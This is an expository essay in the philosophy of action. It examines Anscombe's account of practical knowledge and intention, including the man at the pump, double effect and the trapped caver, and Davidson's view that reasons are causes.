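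Anscombe compared human actions to sentences written on a blackboard. Chalk marks are a sentence only because they have a meaning, so nobody could first pick out the sentences and only later discover that one can ask what they mean. Likewise, Anscombe held, nobody could pick out human actions without already having the question "Why?" Schwenkler contrasts this with a bag of apples, which would be a bag of apples even if nobody had ever wondered what things weigh. Millgram suggested that an intention is the arrangement of an action's steps, which left open where the arrangement comes from. On Schwenkler's reading, it comes from the agent's own understanding of the steps.

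But Schwenkler concludes that an agent's understanding has to guide her movements as well as give them a form. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that say, as the wind blows them about, "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way". Their thoughts might fit their movements perfectly, and might even connect them as means and ends, yet the leaves would have moved the same way without thinking anything. Schwenkler finds the missing element in Aquinas's view that knowledge is fully practical only if it concerns something the knower can bring about and she has it for the sake of bringing that about.

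By this standard, the knowledge an agent needs in order to act is not always practical. Vashti could not crack eggs intentionally without knowing that they were eggs, but she knows this speculatively, because she has no power to turn other things into eggs. Anscombe's own example is someone who is pushed and slides down a bank. He may be able to stop himself but decide to enjoy the ride. He knows that he is sliding and that he could stop, but this knowledge is also speculative, because he isn't using it in order to slide.

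Kieran Setiya, in *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2016), argues that even Anscombe thought practical knowledge was only sometimes the cause of what it understands. On his reading, it is the formal cause when what is known has the form of an executed intention. He also holds that people have practical knowledge of what they have done, are doing and will do.

### A building project without reports

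Anscombe's model of practical knowledge, in section 45, is a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see. He gets no reports and acts only by giving orders. She admits that he would need a superhuman imagination, and later calls the case very improbable. Someone who is only wondering how to build a house can leave many points open, but this man has to settle everything, and in the right sequence. Özaltun points out that he cannot talk about the roof, then the doors, and then the foundations. Each order has to suit the stage the building has reached, and he has to keep track of that in his head. She adds that he is the agent, rather than the workmen who carry the pillars, because his orders make their carrying and fixing into the building of this house.

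Anscombe answers that the director knows, first of all, what the house is like. An objector replies that the director knows only what it is like *if* the builders have obeyed him. Anscombe responds that she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and asks whether she should have said "This is what I am writing, if my intention is getting executed" or simply "This is what I am writing".

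Özaltun objects to the "if" because anyone can say that a house has three chimneys if what she imagines is true. If the director's knowledge were conditional in this way, he would be no better placed than a daydreamer, even though the house has three chimneys because he ordered them.

But builders sometimes disobey, and chalk sometimes breaks. Suppose the walls are up and the roofers then go home, but the director doesn't hear about it and keeps ordering slates. If he says "The roof is going on," what does he know?

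Anscombe's text is hard to follow here. She grants that the words might have failed to appear on the blackboard, and adds, "my knowledge would have been the same even if this had happened". She then asks how it can be knowledge of what does happen. She says someone might call this "a funny sort of knowledge", since it was still knowledge when the thing known was not the case. But she also says Theophrastus was right that the mistake is in the performance. The paragraph ends there, leaving readers to work out which of these remarks she accepted.

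### What the director knows once the roofers have gone

One way to let the director keep some knowledge is to distinguish what he is up to from what is happening. Moran discusses David Velleman's example of a man out walking who suddenly has no idea what he is doing. The man could still make many true statements about himself and his surroundings, but he could not pick out the one that gives his action. The director, by contrast, is talking, sitting down and spending a client's money, but he says at once that he is putting on a roof.

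As Özaltun presents Moran's view, this description is all that the agent knows without observation, and it amounts to knowledge of what happens only if the action succeeds. So the director keeps his description but does not know that a roof is going on. This view has some truth, since most people would say he knew what he was up to. But Özaltun objects that it leaves unclear how the director's knowledge bears on what gets built. A description he would have whether or not the action succeeded also seems uncomfortably close to the conditional knowledge that Anscombe rejected.

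Özaltun answers that the director knows nothing about a roof going on, because no roof is going on. To reconcile this with Anscombe's text, she reads the paragraph as a conversation. The remark that the knowledge would have been the same comes from an imaginary opponent, of the kind Wittgenstein used, who starts from a commonplace and slips in a mistake. Özaltun takes "someone might say" and an exclamation mark as signs that Anscombe is making fun of this opponent. On this reading, the director fails to know because he fails to get the roof built, not because he has misread any evidence. Özaltun infers that acting is itself a way of knowing, which fails when the action fails.

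Anscombe's paragraph has no quotation marks to show where one speaker stops. In 2011 Adrian Haddock took the disputed remark as Anscombe's own and thought it concerned a hitch in an action still under way. But other passages favour Özaltun's conclusion. Anscombe imagines a man pumping water through a pipe that, unknown to him, has a hole in it. She writes that his claim to be replenishing the water supply is not true, and adds that we might say jokingly that he is replenishing it when he manifestly isn't. On Özaltun's reading, the director cannot tell from his chair when he stopped knowing. Eyesight is limited in the same way, since someone walking past a row of lemons may not notice where the real ones end and the wax ones begin.

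Schwenkler agrees that the director is wrong, and thinks that Anscombe should have conceded more. In her example, a man pumps water that he knows someone has poisoned to a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live. If the pipe has a hole in it, he suffers a *practical failure*, because he chose sensible means and they did not work. If he is at the wrong pump, he has made a *practical error*, a mistake in reasoning about the means. The director suffers a practical failure when he loses his roofers, but he would have made a practical error if he had been telephoning his orders to the wrong site.

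Schwenkler then imagines that the man succeeds by luck. There are two identical pumps, only one of which serves the leaders' house, and he happens to have noticed only that one. Schwenkler thinks the man replenishes their supply intentionally but does not know he is doing so, because he could so easily have been wrong. Donald Davidson's man making carbon copies is a better-known example of the same type.

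In a further variation, the man has a device that shows how much poison is in the leaders' water. He knows that he is poisoning their supply because he sees the level rising, and he would do something about it if the level stopped rising. Schwenkler counts this as practical knowledge because it guides the action, even though it rests on perception. By the same reasoning, a director with a telephone line to the site could have practical knowledge of the roof, and better grounds for it than Anscombe's director had.

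Anscombe would have replied that there are "two knowledges" in such a case. One is the account the man could give of his action without appealing to observation, and the other is the speculative account of what is happening to the water. Schwenkler doubts that we can separate them, since the man cannot know that he is replenishing the supply unless he knows that water is getting through. Falvey compares the role of perception with its role in a mathematical proof, where people have to see the lines on the page but do not cite seeing them as a premise. But if somebody asked the man with the device how he knew he was replenishing the supply, he would naturally say, "I can see that I am."

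Schwenkler traces Anscombe's mistake to her use of God's knowledge as a model. God needs no materials and can know the world just by making it, whereas human agents depend on pipes and roofers, which may fail them. Schwenkler is convincing about the device but departs a long way from Anscombe. He still calls practical knowledge "non-observational", but means only that agents do not watch their actions as detached onlookers.

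Campbell proposes that the state of mind involved in practical knowledge is intention, whereas speculative knowledge involves belief. Most philosophers assume that all knowledge involves belief. To allow for knowledge without belief, she borrows John Hyman's account, on which knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason. She argues that an intention can give someone that ability, as a belief can.

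The proposal can account for the director, who still intends to be putting on a roof but does not know that he is, because there is no fact for him to use as a reason. Campbell suggests that in a case like this, a mistaken performance undermines his practical knowledge, and a false belief, if he has one, undermines his speculative knowledge. Campbell can also explain why drinking coffee is intentional and slopping some of it over the side is not, even though the drinker knows that she is doing both. If both pieces of knowledge involved only belief, we would still need to explain why one of them shapes the action and the other only records it.

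The lucky man at the pump is a harder case for Campbell. She holds that practical knowledge needs no grounds in evidence or perception, because the performance has to match the judgment and not the other way round. So it seems that the man does know what he is doing. Anthony Kenny similarly held that practical knowledge requires true belief but no grounds. Schwenkler finds this as strange as the idea of knowing something that is not so.

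Perhaps the lucky man lacks skill. O'Connell (2020) argues that know-how has a place in practical knowledge that two recent accounts have missed. On the first, which he calls Formalism, the agent's knowledge gives her action its form. On the second, Normativism, an action is itself a judgment about what to do. According to *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, this idea is attractive because whatever explains how agents know their judgments would also explain how they know their actions. O'Connell thinks neither account shows how practical knowledge can produce its object and still be non-observational.

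An appeal to know-how fits the director's case while the work is going well. A novice reading orders out of a manual might get a house built, but only a master builder could be confident, without any reports, that the walls were standing. But if the roofers have left, what the master builder says is false, though he is as skilled as ever. Even when the work goes well, skill alone cannot be enough for knowing what one is doing, since many people know how to write "I am a fool" on a blackboard and are not writing it.

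### Seeing and touching what one works on

Unlike the director, most agents can see and touch what they are working on. In *Knowledge Aided by Observation* (2024), Haddock considers actions in which a person acts on something else, such as opening a window or ringing a bell. He first rules out the idea that observation helps by letting agents identify themselves as the person acting, since people who ring bells on purpose do not have to do this. Suppose a man sees that somebody is ringing a bell, realises that he is that person, and concludes that he is ringing it. He has learned about himself much as he might have learned about a stranger. Anscombe's example of someone who lacks practical knowledge is such a man, who exclaims, "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it!"

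Haddock proposes that a woman opening a window has a single piece of knowledge with two sides. She knows, without observing anyone, that she herself is acting. She also knows the window, by sight and touch, as something other than herself. Haddock finds the same two sides in ordinary seeing. Someone who sees a window knows that it is affecting *her*, again without having to identify herself. But the window merely affects a spectator, whereas the woman is doing something to it. If someone covers the woman's eyes, she may carry on and still know that she is opening the window, though she may no longer know how far she has got.

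Li accepts this account but criticises it as unfinished. Haddock denies that an inference joins the two sides but doesn't explain what does join them. He also says little about how an agent's perception differs from a spectator's, except that the agent is active.

Li finds answers to both questions in Jean-Paul Sartre. For Sartre, anyone who is conscious of a window is also, in the same act, conscious of herself. This self-consciousness is the way the window is present *to her*, not a second awareness on top of the first. Sartre also thought that people perceive things in practical terms from the start. A commuter sees a tram that needs catching, without first seeing a tram and then working out that it would be good to run. Similarly, Li suggests, someone writing sees the margin as a barrier, and the strokes already on the page guide the next ones.

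Li uses this to go beyond both Anscombe and Schwenkler. Anscombe allowed that observation can enable an action, as light enables reading. Schwenkler held that observation can be the ground on which an agent knows what she is doing. Li holds that an agent's perception is part of practical knowledge, but denies that it is evidence. Li points out that even someone writing with her eyes shut can feel the pen and the paper.

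Li describes practical knowledge of opening a window as a unity of seeing the window as something to be opened and being aware that it is oneself who intends to open it. A woman tugging at a stuck window has both, but the window is not opening. Li even recommends speaking of consciousness instead of knowledge here, because awareness need not be accurate. But Anscombe claimed that the woman *knows* she is opening the window, and she cannot know this if it isn't so. The view also has difficulty with the director, who perceives nothing of the site. If perception is part of all practical knowledge, he has none even while the builders are doing everything he asks. Haddock avoids this problem by claiming only that *one kind* of practical knowledge has observation as one of its sides.

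### Being right about the aim and wrong about the water

According to the perspective claim, what an agent intends depends on how she understands what she is doing. If her understanding is a formal cause, it also helps to make her action the action it is. An observer who described every movement of Vashti's hand but left out her understanding could not tell whether she was making a soufflé or an omelette. Campbell uses this dependence to explain why an agent's word about what she is doing carries special weight. If a woman is drinking her coffee intentionally only because she knows that she is drinking it, nobody else's knowledge can make her drinking intentional.

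But an agent's understanding of what he is doing cannot by itself make it happen. The man at the pump thinks he is filling the cistern, and so filling it is the aim of his pumping. Round the corner, a boy is watching the water pour out through a hole in the pipe. The boy knows better than the man what is happening to the water. If the man insists that he is filling the cistern, the boy can show him the hole to prove him wrong, but the hole doesn't show that the man wasn't trying to fill it.

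## Whether saying so can settle what one intends, 1957 to 1982

Anscombe invented the man at the pump, in section 23 of *Intention*, to ask whether an intentional action has one description that is *the* description of what the agent is doing. The boy at the leaking pipe could correct the man about the water, but not about what he was trying to do, and a man who knows this may try to take advantage of it. In section 25 Anscombe asks whether the agent can choose that description for himself.

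### The man at the pump

A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. A few party chiefs live in the house with their immediate families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that if the people in the house die, good men will come to power and govern well. He has told the man at the pump about the poison and the calculation.

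In the passage that God and the Good Life reprints, Anscombe then lists true statements about the man, any of which would answer "What is he doing?" His arm is going up and down. Muscles with Latin names are contracting, and certain substances are forming in his nerve fibres. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face. The pump is clicking in a noticeable rhythm. He is presumably also wearing out his shoes.

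The question "Why?" sorts them.

| What he is doing | What he says if we ask him why | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Moving his arm up and down | "I'm working the pump." | Intended |
| Working the pump | "I'm filling up their water supply." | Intended |
| Replenishing the water supply | "I'm poisoning them." | Intended |
| Poisoning the people in the house | "To get rid of them." | Intended |
| Making the pump click | "It just does that." | Foreseen |
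| Wearing out his shoes | "I can't help that." | Foreseen |
| Producing substances in his nerve fibres | "I didn't know I was." | Unknown |
| Casting a shadow like a face | "I didn't know I was." | Unknown |

If the man had discovered that he could vary the clicks and was beating out a tune for fun, he would be making the rhythm intentionally too, even if his movements were the same.

The first four descriptions form a series, which Anscombe called the A–D order. Each after the first gives the intention with which he does the one before, so he moves his arm in order to work the pump, and works the pump in order to replenish the supply. The last gives the intention with which he does all the others. Each new description takes in wider circumstances, such as where the pipe leads and what is in the water, but no extra movement by the man. Anscombe therefore counted one action with four descriptions,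 and thought we could speak either of four intentions or of one. Speaks makes the same point about typing a handout for a seminar. We can say that he types in order to produce the handout and produces it in order to be ready for the seminar, or that he does all of it to be ready. The tune on the pump is not part of the series, because beating it out doesn't help to poison anyone.

While the man moves his arm up and down at the pump, he is poisoning the people in the house, in the imperfective sense in which the woman who stepped off the kerb was crossing the road. Anscombe asked when he poisons them, since nobody is poisoned until they drink, and by then he may be at home in bed. He does nothing later that could be the poisoning. Once they have drunk the water and died, he has poisoned them, and he did it by pumping.

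The series also comes to an end. If we keep asking why, the man may say that he wants good men in power, but he is not putting them in power as he pumps. He only hopes that they will get in. Millgram explains this break by the limits of the man's understanding, since the man knows how pumping delivers poison but not how the deaths would lead to a better world. Millgram counts bringing down the regime as part of what the man is doing and puts the break just before utopia. The essay from God and the Good Life goes further and includes saving hundreds of lives among the man's intentional actions. That seems too generous, because whether anybody is saved depends on what the next government does.

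Years later Anscombe gave a similar series of descriptions. A man puts ink on paper, signs his name, and so joins a petition that is part of a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation. He is keeping a promise to some conspirators and wants to avoid trouble with them. If he said that he was only putting ink on paper, he would be giving the first description and leaving out the rest, much as Truman's defenders did when they spoke only of a signature.

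### "I was only doing my job"

In section 25 Anscombe changes the story. The man pumps water for this house every day, for wages. The poisoner tells him about the poison, and he goes on pumping as usual. When someone asks him why he poisoned the household, he replies, in the words of Anscombe's table of contents, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping".

Unlike the man with the squeaky saw, who pleaded ignorance, he admits that he knew about the poison. But he mentions no aim that the poisoning served and no past wrong that it avenged. He gives a reason for pumping and denies that the poison had anything to do with it. Anscombe concludes that if he is telling the truth, he replenished the water supply intentionally but did not intentionally poison anyone. Poisoning people, like wearing out his shoes, was something he knew he was doing but not his aim in pumping. Michon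 (2019), in *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions*, points out that she had no doubt this conclusion was right.

Many people would say that he poisoned them intentionally, since he knew about the poison and carried on. Michael Bratman and others accommodate this reaction by allowing that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. For example, a runner who reluctantly wears a cherished pair of shoes in a marathon, knowing that the race will ruin them, may ruin them intentionally without intending to. In these terms, the poisoning is intentional but unintended. Both sides agree that the man was not pumping in order to kill anyone, but they disagree about whether "intentionally" should cover what he did knowingly and could have avoided.

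*The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (Cavanaugh 2015) quotes a passage of *Intention* in which Anscombe calls something voluntary though not intentional if the agent knew beforehand that it would accompany his intentional action and could have prevented it by giving up the action. By this definition, the man at the pump poisoned the household voluntarily, because he could have stopped pumping.

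Michon compares the man at the pump with an arsonist who knows that there are people in a house, doesn't care, and burns it down for some other reason. The arsonist does not intend their deaths, but he is still a murderer. The man at the pump may be one too, even if his reply is true, since it would establish only what he was aiming at.

In her summary of the section, Anscombe asks, "Can one determine one's intentions just by what one says they are?" In the text, she calls the idea that a man can do so by making a little speech to himself "obvious bosh". The question arises because the only difference between the indifferent worker and a willing accomplice seems to be what each of them says, so it can look as if the worker's reply settles what he intends.

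Her reason is that the speech commits him to an account of the rest of his behaviour, and that account may be false. If he claims he was doing his usual job, pumping must in fact be his usual job, and he will have to explain anything he did outside his duties that helped the poisoning along. Anscombe imagines the man calling away someone from the house who was about to notice something strange about the water source. He then needs a believable answer to "Why did you call him?" other than "so that he wouldn't see". He might have one, for example that he dreaded the uproar that would follow if the plot came out, but several such incidents would give us good reason not to believe him.

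What the man was paid for also matters. Michon reports that Anscombe thought that if the poisoner had hired the man to pump the poisoned water, the man would be poisoning the household intentionally, even if he cared only about the money. Delivering the poison would then be how he earned it. The man in section 25 gets the same wage whether the water is clean or poisoned, so the poison doesn't help him earn it.

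Suppose, though, that the man does exactly what he does every morning, so there is nothing suspicious to explain. He may have gone to work for his wages, indifferent to the deaths. Or he may have meant to stay at home with a bad back, until he remembered the poison and went in because he hated the party chiefs. Someone watching him would see no difference. Anscombe accepts that at this point we have no further way to check his story, and that only he can say which reason he had. He could still be lying or deceiving himself. If he tells the truth, his word settles the question for us, because we have no other way to find out, but his reason for going to the pump was already settled before he spoke.

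### A performance in the mind

The man gave his reply afterwards, when he had something to hide. In section 27 Anscombe asks whether "an interior act of intention" at the time could ever decide what a person is really doing. She supposes that the man tells himself, as he works the handle, that he is only doing his usual job, and she asks with what intention he says this. Presumably he says it to avoid thinking of himself as a poisoner, so saying it is also something he does on purpose. If actions got their intentions from such inner acts, this one would need another inner act to give it its intention, and so on without end.

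Speaks summarizes a simpler argument against the idea. Someone can say to himself "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke, without intending to be honest. So thinking the words can't be the same as having the intention.

Anscombe does allow that a thought can sometimes change what a person is doing. A man might embrace an acquaintance warmly while thinking contemptuously what a fool the other man is. He means his affection ironically, and although he gives no sign of it and perhaps nobody will ever know, an account of the embrace that left out his contempt would be wrong. But he has to mean the contemptuous words, not just have them occur to him. Anscombe concludes that intention is "never a performance in the mind", though a seriously meant thought can affect the correct account of some actions, namely those that signify something, as an embrace signifies affection. Pumping water doesn't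 signify anything in this way, so the man at the pump cannot turn it into something harmless by thinking hard about his wages.

This conclusion allows for the unexecuted intention of section 4, which can remain "a purely interior thing", in the words Holton quotes. The man who tells nobody that he is going to the zoo on Thursday has such an intention, but he need not have performed any inner ceremony to have it.

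In section 4, Anscombe advises beginning with what a man actually does. Wiseman finds this advice reflected in the layout of the book, where 46 of the 52 sections are about what makes actions intentional. The pump example shows how the advice works. If we begin with what the man is doing, we have a short list of things he could be aiming at and know what to ask him about, whereas beginning with his mind would leave us with only his word for what was in it.

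Speaks objects that how we find out about intentions does not show what they are, and the objection has some force here. If the man calls someone away from the water source, that is evidence that he is lying, but what he is lying about could still be a state of mind. The checks in section 25 therefore don't count against the mental-state view. Nor does the argument in section 27, which is about inner acts. Speaks adds that Anscombe, for understandable historical reasons, never considered the view that people intend things by being in certain brain states, which count as intentions because of how they relate to one another and to outside events. (Millgram notes that she argued against brain states in later work.) On such a view, muttering a formula over the pump would not give the man a new intention, any more than muttering "I believe it is raining" would give him a new belief. So a philosopher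 can hold that intentions are states of mind and still agree with everything Anscombe says about the little speech.

### Directing one's intention

Four years after the book appeared, Anscombe (1961) returned to the little speech, this time as an excuse for killing. She wrote *War and Murder* for fellow Catholics about the *principle of double effect*, which says that it can be permissible to do something with a foreseen bad effect, provided that the bad effect is neither one's aim nor one's means to it. Theologians have usually added that the good effect must outweigh the bad one.

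Anscombe thought that everyone relies on this distinction. If a man goes to prison rather than do something wrong, and loses his job as a result, no reasonable person would say that he lost it intentionally just because he knew it would happen. A doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that could kill her before the illness does, but giving her the same drug in order to kill her would be very different. Anscombe mentions an English judge who lacked the distinction and so resorted to saying that the drug had not really caused such a death, though a post mortem showed that it had.

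She also thought that absolute prohibitions would collapse without the distinction between what one intends and what one merely foresees. Cavanaugh illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he does, the others will go free, and if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. If Jim were as answerable for the deaths he foresees as for those he intends, he would commit many murders by refusing to commit one, and he could not obey the rule against murder. Anscombe would tell Jim that he is not a murderer if he refuses, since the deaths are neither his aim nor his means.

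But Anscombe complained that Catholics had been abusing the principle since the seventeenth century. She blamed a picture of the mind, which she traced to Descartes, on which an intention is an inner act a person can produce at will. If that were right, and if intentions determine whether an action is good or bad, then anyone could make any action lawful by "directing" their intention. In practice, she says, directing an intention this way amounts to "making a little speech to yourself: 'What I mean to be doing is…'"

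Her examples are doctrines that the Catholic Church had condemned. Under one, a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he does it only to avoid being sacked. Under another, it is not simony, the buying of spiritual benefits, to offer a priest money as an inducement rather than as a price. Michon adds the duellist, whom Pascal made famous in his attack on the Jesuits. The duellist intends only to take a walk with his sword where his enemy happens to be, and then to defend himself. Anscombe herself was arguing against the bomber of cities who excuses himself in this way. She knew a boy whose schoolmaster had taught him that the victims at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were there by accident.

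The servant with the ladder is in the position of someone hired to pump poisoned water. His master needs someone to hold the ladder so that he can climb in, and the servant keeps his job by helping him do it. He sounds much like the man at the pump in section 25, who was also only doing his job. But a servant would be more like that man if he left a ladder against the wall every night because it belonged there, and knew that a burglar had started to use it. He might be very much to blame, but he would not be leaving the ladder there in order to help the burglar.

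Anscombe's rule against the little speech was that people intend the means they take to their ends, whatever they tell themselves. As in the A–D order, a bomber who burns cities to make a government surrender cannot remove the burning from the series by thinking about the surrender. Anscombe applied the rule to her own side too. She dismissed the high-minded suggestion that rulers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers as long as they don't intend to, and thought that someone who could fool himself that way could justify anything.

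Anscombe admitted that it can be difficult to tell the means from something inseparable from the means in the circumstances. She answered with Samuel Johnson's remark that twilight doesn't prevent us from telling day from night, and said that obliterating a city is not a borderline case. She did not say how to deal with borderline cases.

### The trapped caver

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described a case in which a party of cavers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave with the others behind him. Floodwater is rising. The others have a stick of dynamite and will drown unless they use it to blast him out of the way. In one version his head is inside the cave and he will drown with them. In another his head is outside, and rescuers will free him in time if the others leave him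 alone.

Suppose the cavers use the dynamite and afterwards explain that they never intended to kill the man blocking the exit. They intended only to clear the exit, and would have been delighted if he had survived. Their explanation has some merit, although it sounds like a bad joke, as Foot saw. The cavers need his body out of the hole, but they don't need him to be dead. If he somehow landed on the hillside with a few bruises, their plan would have succeeded completely. The man in the original pump case, by contrast, would have failed if the party chiefs had drunk the water and lived.

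One natural answer is that blowing a man to pieces is too *close* to killing him for anyone to intend the first and not the second. This answer requires saying how close is too close, a difficulty philosophers now call the problem of closeness. Foot thought the problem counted against resting moral judgments on the distinction between intending and foreseeing, though she later decided she had been wrong to call the distinction irrelevant.

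Anscombe took up the case in "Action, Intention and 'Double Effect'", a 1982 lecture. She had become more cautious about double effect. As an undergraduate in 1939, she had written, in a pamphlet Cavanaugh quotes, that a grave side effect is excusable only if an action does more good than harm overall. By 1982 she thought it a mistake to combine the conditions of double effect in one package. If a balance of good over evil could justify causing a death, she no longer saw why it couldn't justify an intentional killing. She kept only what she called the *principle of side-effects*, that the prohibition on murder does not cover every death a person causes without intending it. She thought further principles were needed to determine which of those deaths are permissible.

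Michon finds Anscombe's worry about the balance of consequences puzzling, because in the traditional doctrine people weigh the consequences only after establishing that the bad effect is not intended. The weighing could therefore never excuse an intentional killing. But he agrees that no list of conditions should license an action automatically.

In Anscombe's version of the cave, the party can escape either by blowing up the trapped man or by moving a rock to open another way out, which will crush his head. According to Michon, she thought it plain that blowing him up would be killing him intentionally. She admitted that some of the cavers might refuse to do that but be willing to move the rock. But if the rock is right above his head, so that moving it immediately crushes him, she thought it absurd for them to say only "I am removing a rock which is in the way". They would be picking a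 description that suited them and presenting it as the only one under which they were acting intentionally. She compared them to a man who moves a knife through a region of space in which there happens to be a living human body. "Nonsense," she imagined us saying to him, "doing *that* is doing *this*".

She judged differently if the rock was some way off and might hit the man as it rolled. The cavers could then say without absurdity that they did not intend to kill him, though someone very strict might still refuse to move the rock.

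Michon doubts that distance and uncertainty can separate intended deaths from side effects. If a rock one metre from the man's head makes the killing intentional and a rock a hundred metres away does not, there should be a point in between where the intention disappears, which is hard to believe. The same goes for the probability that the rock will hit him. Some deaths that seem to be mere side effects are also both near and certain. When the crew of a damaged submarine seal a door to keep the vessel from sinking, they know the people on the other side will die, but very few of us would say they intend those deaths.

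John Finnis, a legal philosopher whom Michon quotes, thinks that Anscombe's appeal to physical immediacy is "a confusion of categories", because what a person intends depends on his plan, not on physical facts such as how quickly one event follows another. In 1957 Anscombe had no doubt that a man who pumps poisoned water for his pay does not intentionally poison anyone. Yet his pumping is about as close to poisoning as it could be, since he knowingly does both with one movement of his arm. Finnis remarks that he knows of no argument she ever gave against this analysis.

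Michon thinks that Anscombe had noticed the discrepancy, and he reports a suggestion of hers that might remove it. If a man knows that moving the rock is also killing the caver, it may follow that he kills the caver *intentionally*, though it does not follow that he moves the rock *with the intention of* killing him. This would support her verdict about the cave. But it would also make the indifferent worker in section 25 an intentional poisoner, since he knows that filling the cistern is poisoning the household. Anscombe would then be close to the usage that Bratman prefers, on which the poisoning is intentional but unintended, and would have to give up the conclusion she had been so sure of.

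Michon's own solution is to keep the 1957 analysis. The cavers do not intend to kill the man, but they kill him knowingly and voluntarily and may still be guilty of murder, so they gain very little by insisting on what they intended. This is the most consistent position available to Anscombe, but it weakens her case against the killing. In a late paper that Cavanaugh quotes, she described the intentional killing of the innocent as the hard core of murder, and it was this core that she held to be forbidden whatever the consequences. If the cavers don't kill the man intentionally, the killing is outside this core, and she would need some other argument to show that they must not do it even to save everyone else in the cave. She therefore had a reason to want the killing to count as intentional, but that reason is not evidence that it was.

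*What have I done?* (Chappell 2013) rejects closeness, foresight and probability as tests of what we do intentionally, and appeals instead to our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Most people would regard setting off dynamite against a man's body as a way of killing him, but would not regard sealing a door in a submarine as a way of killing the people behind it. This shared understanding fits both cases better than physical distance does, and it explains why Anscombe could say "Nonsense" without first producing a theory. It is less helpful about the rock above the man's head, where people who share the same understanding of killing may still disagree. It also gives other people a larger part in deciding what the man at the pump did intentionally than he would want them to have.

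### How far the agent's word goes

Anscombe denies that a person can settle what she intends by announcing it, to other people or to herself, because the announcement is either a report that may be false or one more thing she does for a purpose. This also holds for the man who embraces someone ironically, since his contempt changes his action only if he really means it.

Anscombe accepts, with limits, that agents have authority over what they intend. When the man at the pump says he is pumping for his wages, we have to believe him only if his account fits his job, his pay and whatever else he did that morning. If two accounts fit equally well, his word counts for more than anyone else's could, and someone who thinks he is lying can only doubt him.

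The perspective claim is central to Anscombe's 1957 account. Whether the man is poisoning the household intentionally depends on whether, as he understands it, he is pumping in order to deliver the poison. Her 1982 lecture qualifies this. If she is right about the rock, some descriptions are so closely tied to what an agent has chosen to do that the agent can't disown them, however little they had to do with the agent's reasons. The agent must still know that the descriptions are true. If the cavers had lit the dynamite thinking that only rubble and an old coat blocked the exit, Anscombe would not have said, even in 1982, that they intentionally killed the man inside the coat.

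## Intention as a state of mind that causes action, 1963 to 1991

Suppose the man at the pump needs his wages, hates the party chiefs, and thinks about both on his way to work. Each gives him a reason to pump. If he pumps only for the wages, something must make that the reason he acted on. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason for which a person acts is the one that causes the action. The paper opens his collected *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

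Many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* illustrates their view with the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". These philosophers did not think the sentence gave a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to change this view, and many philosophers now regard it as obvious that reasons are causes.

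### The word "because"

A woman comes home in the dark and flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light. For Davidson, her reason has two parts. She has a *pro attitude* towards actions that turn on the light, and she believes that flipping the switch is one of them. A pro attitude is any desire, sense of duty or other leaning in favour of actions of a certain kind. Together, the attitude and the belief show what she saw in flipping the switch, and so justify it from her point of view. This justification can be very weak. A man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint has a reason to drink one, even if he never thinks it would be worth doing.

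The woman's desire and belief also determine under which descriptions her action is intentional. If the light alerts a prowler she knows nothing about, she alerts him unintentionally, because neither her desire nor her belief was about prowlers.

Davidson can also explain cases where people say they are acting for no reason. On his view, a woman who says this about drumming her fingers means that she has no reason beyond wanting to drum them. This would let him define an intentional action as one done for a reason, a definition Anscombe had rejected because of cases like the drumming.

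But a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help may exercise only to please a friend. His desire and belief would then justify the exercise without explaining it. Davidson asks what we must add to "He exercised, and he wanted to lose weight" to get "He exercised because he wanted to lose weight". He answers that the desire and belief must cause the exercise.

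Davidson's opponents thought a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. He is approaching the turn, knows he ought to signal, and knows how. Davidson replied that all of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason. Cause and effect is a pattern we already understand, and it would supply what is missing. He wrote that if reasons explain actions by some other pattern, his opponents had to identify it. This challenges them without proving that reasons are causes, and it works only if nobody has a better account of "because".

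Davidson also answered arguments that reasons could not be causes. One was that a cause must be separate from its effect, whereas giving someone's reason only redescribes the action. Davidson pointed out that we often redescribe things by mentioning their causes, as when we call an injury a burn. Another was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want to lose weight will exercise. In reply, he imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law connects events reported on those two pages, but the hurricane still caused the catastrophe. Causation requires only that some law cover the two events under some description, and for reasons and actions that description may be neurological or physical.

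In 1963 Davidson did not think intentions were states of mind. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, there is his desire, his belief and his churchgoing. The phrase "the intention" only describes his going to church more fully and does not name a fourth thing.

### The squirrel house

Davidson gave up this view in "Intending", a 1974 lecture published in 1978. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it, and may never buy a board or pick up a hammer. Davidson called this *pure intending*. If the person has done nothing, we can't be redescribing an action when we talk about his intention. Davidson concluded that the intention is a state the person is in.

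Once he had admitted this state, Davidson saw no reason to confine it to people who never get started. When he writes the word "action", he intends, while forming the "a", to go on to the "c". A moment earlier he intended to write the whole word and had not begun. His attitude to the rest of the word hardly seems to change when the pen touches the paper. Almost every action takes some time, so an intention of the same kind should be present in almost every action. (Some later philosophers accept the continuity and draw the opposite conclusion, that the person with no boards is already in an early phase of building.)

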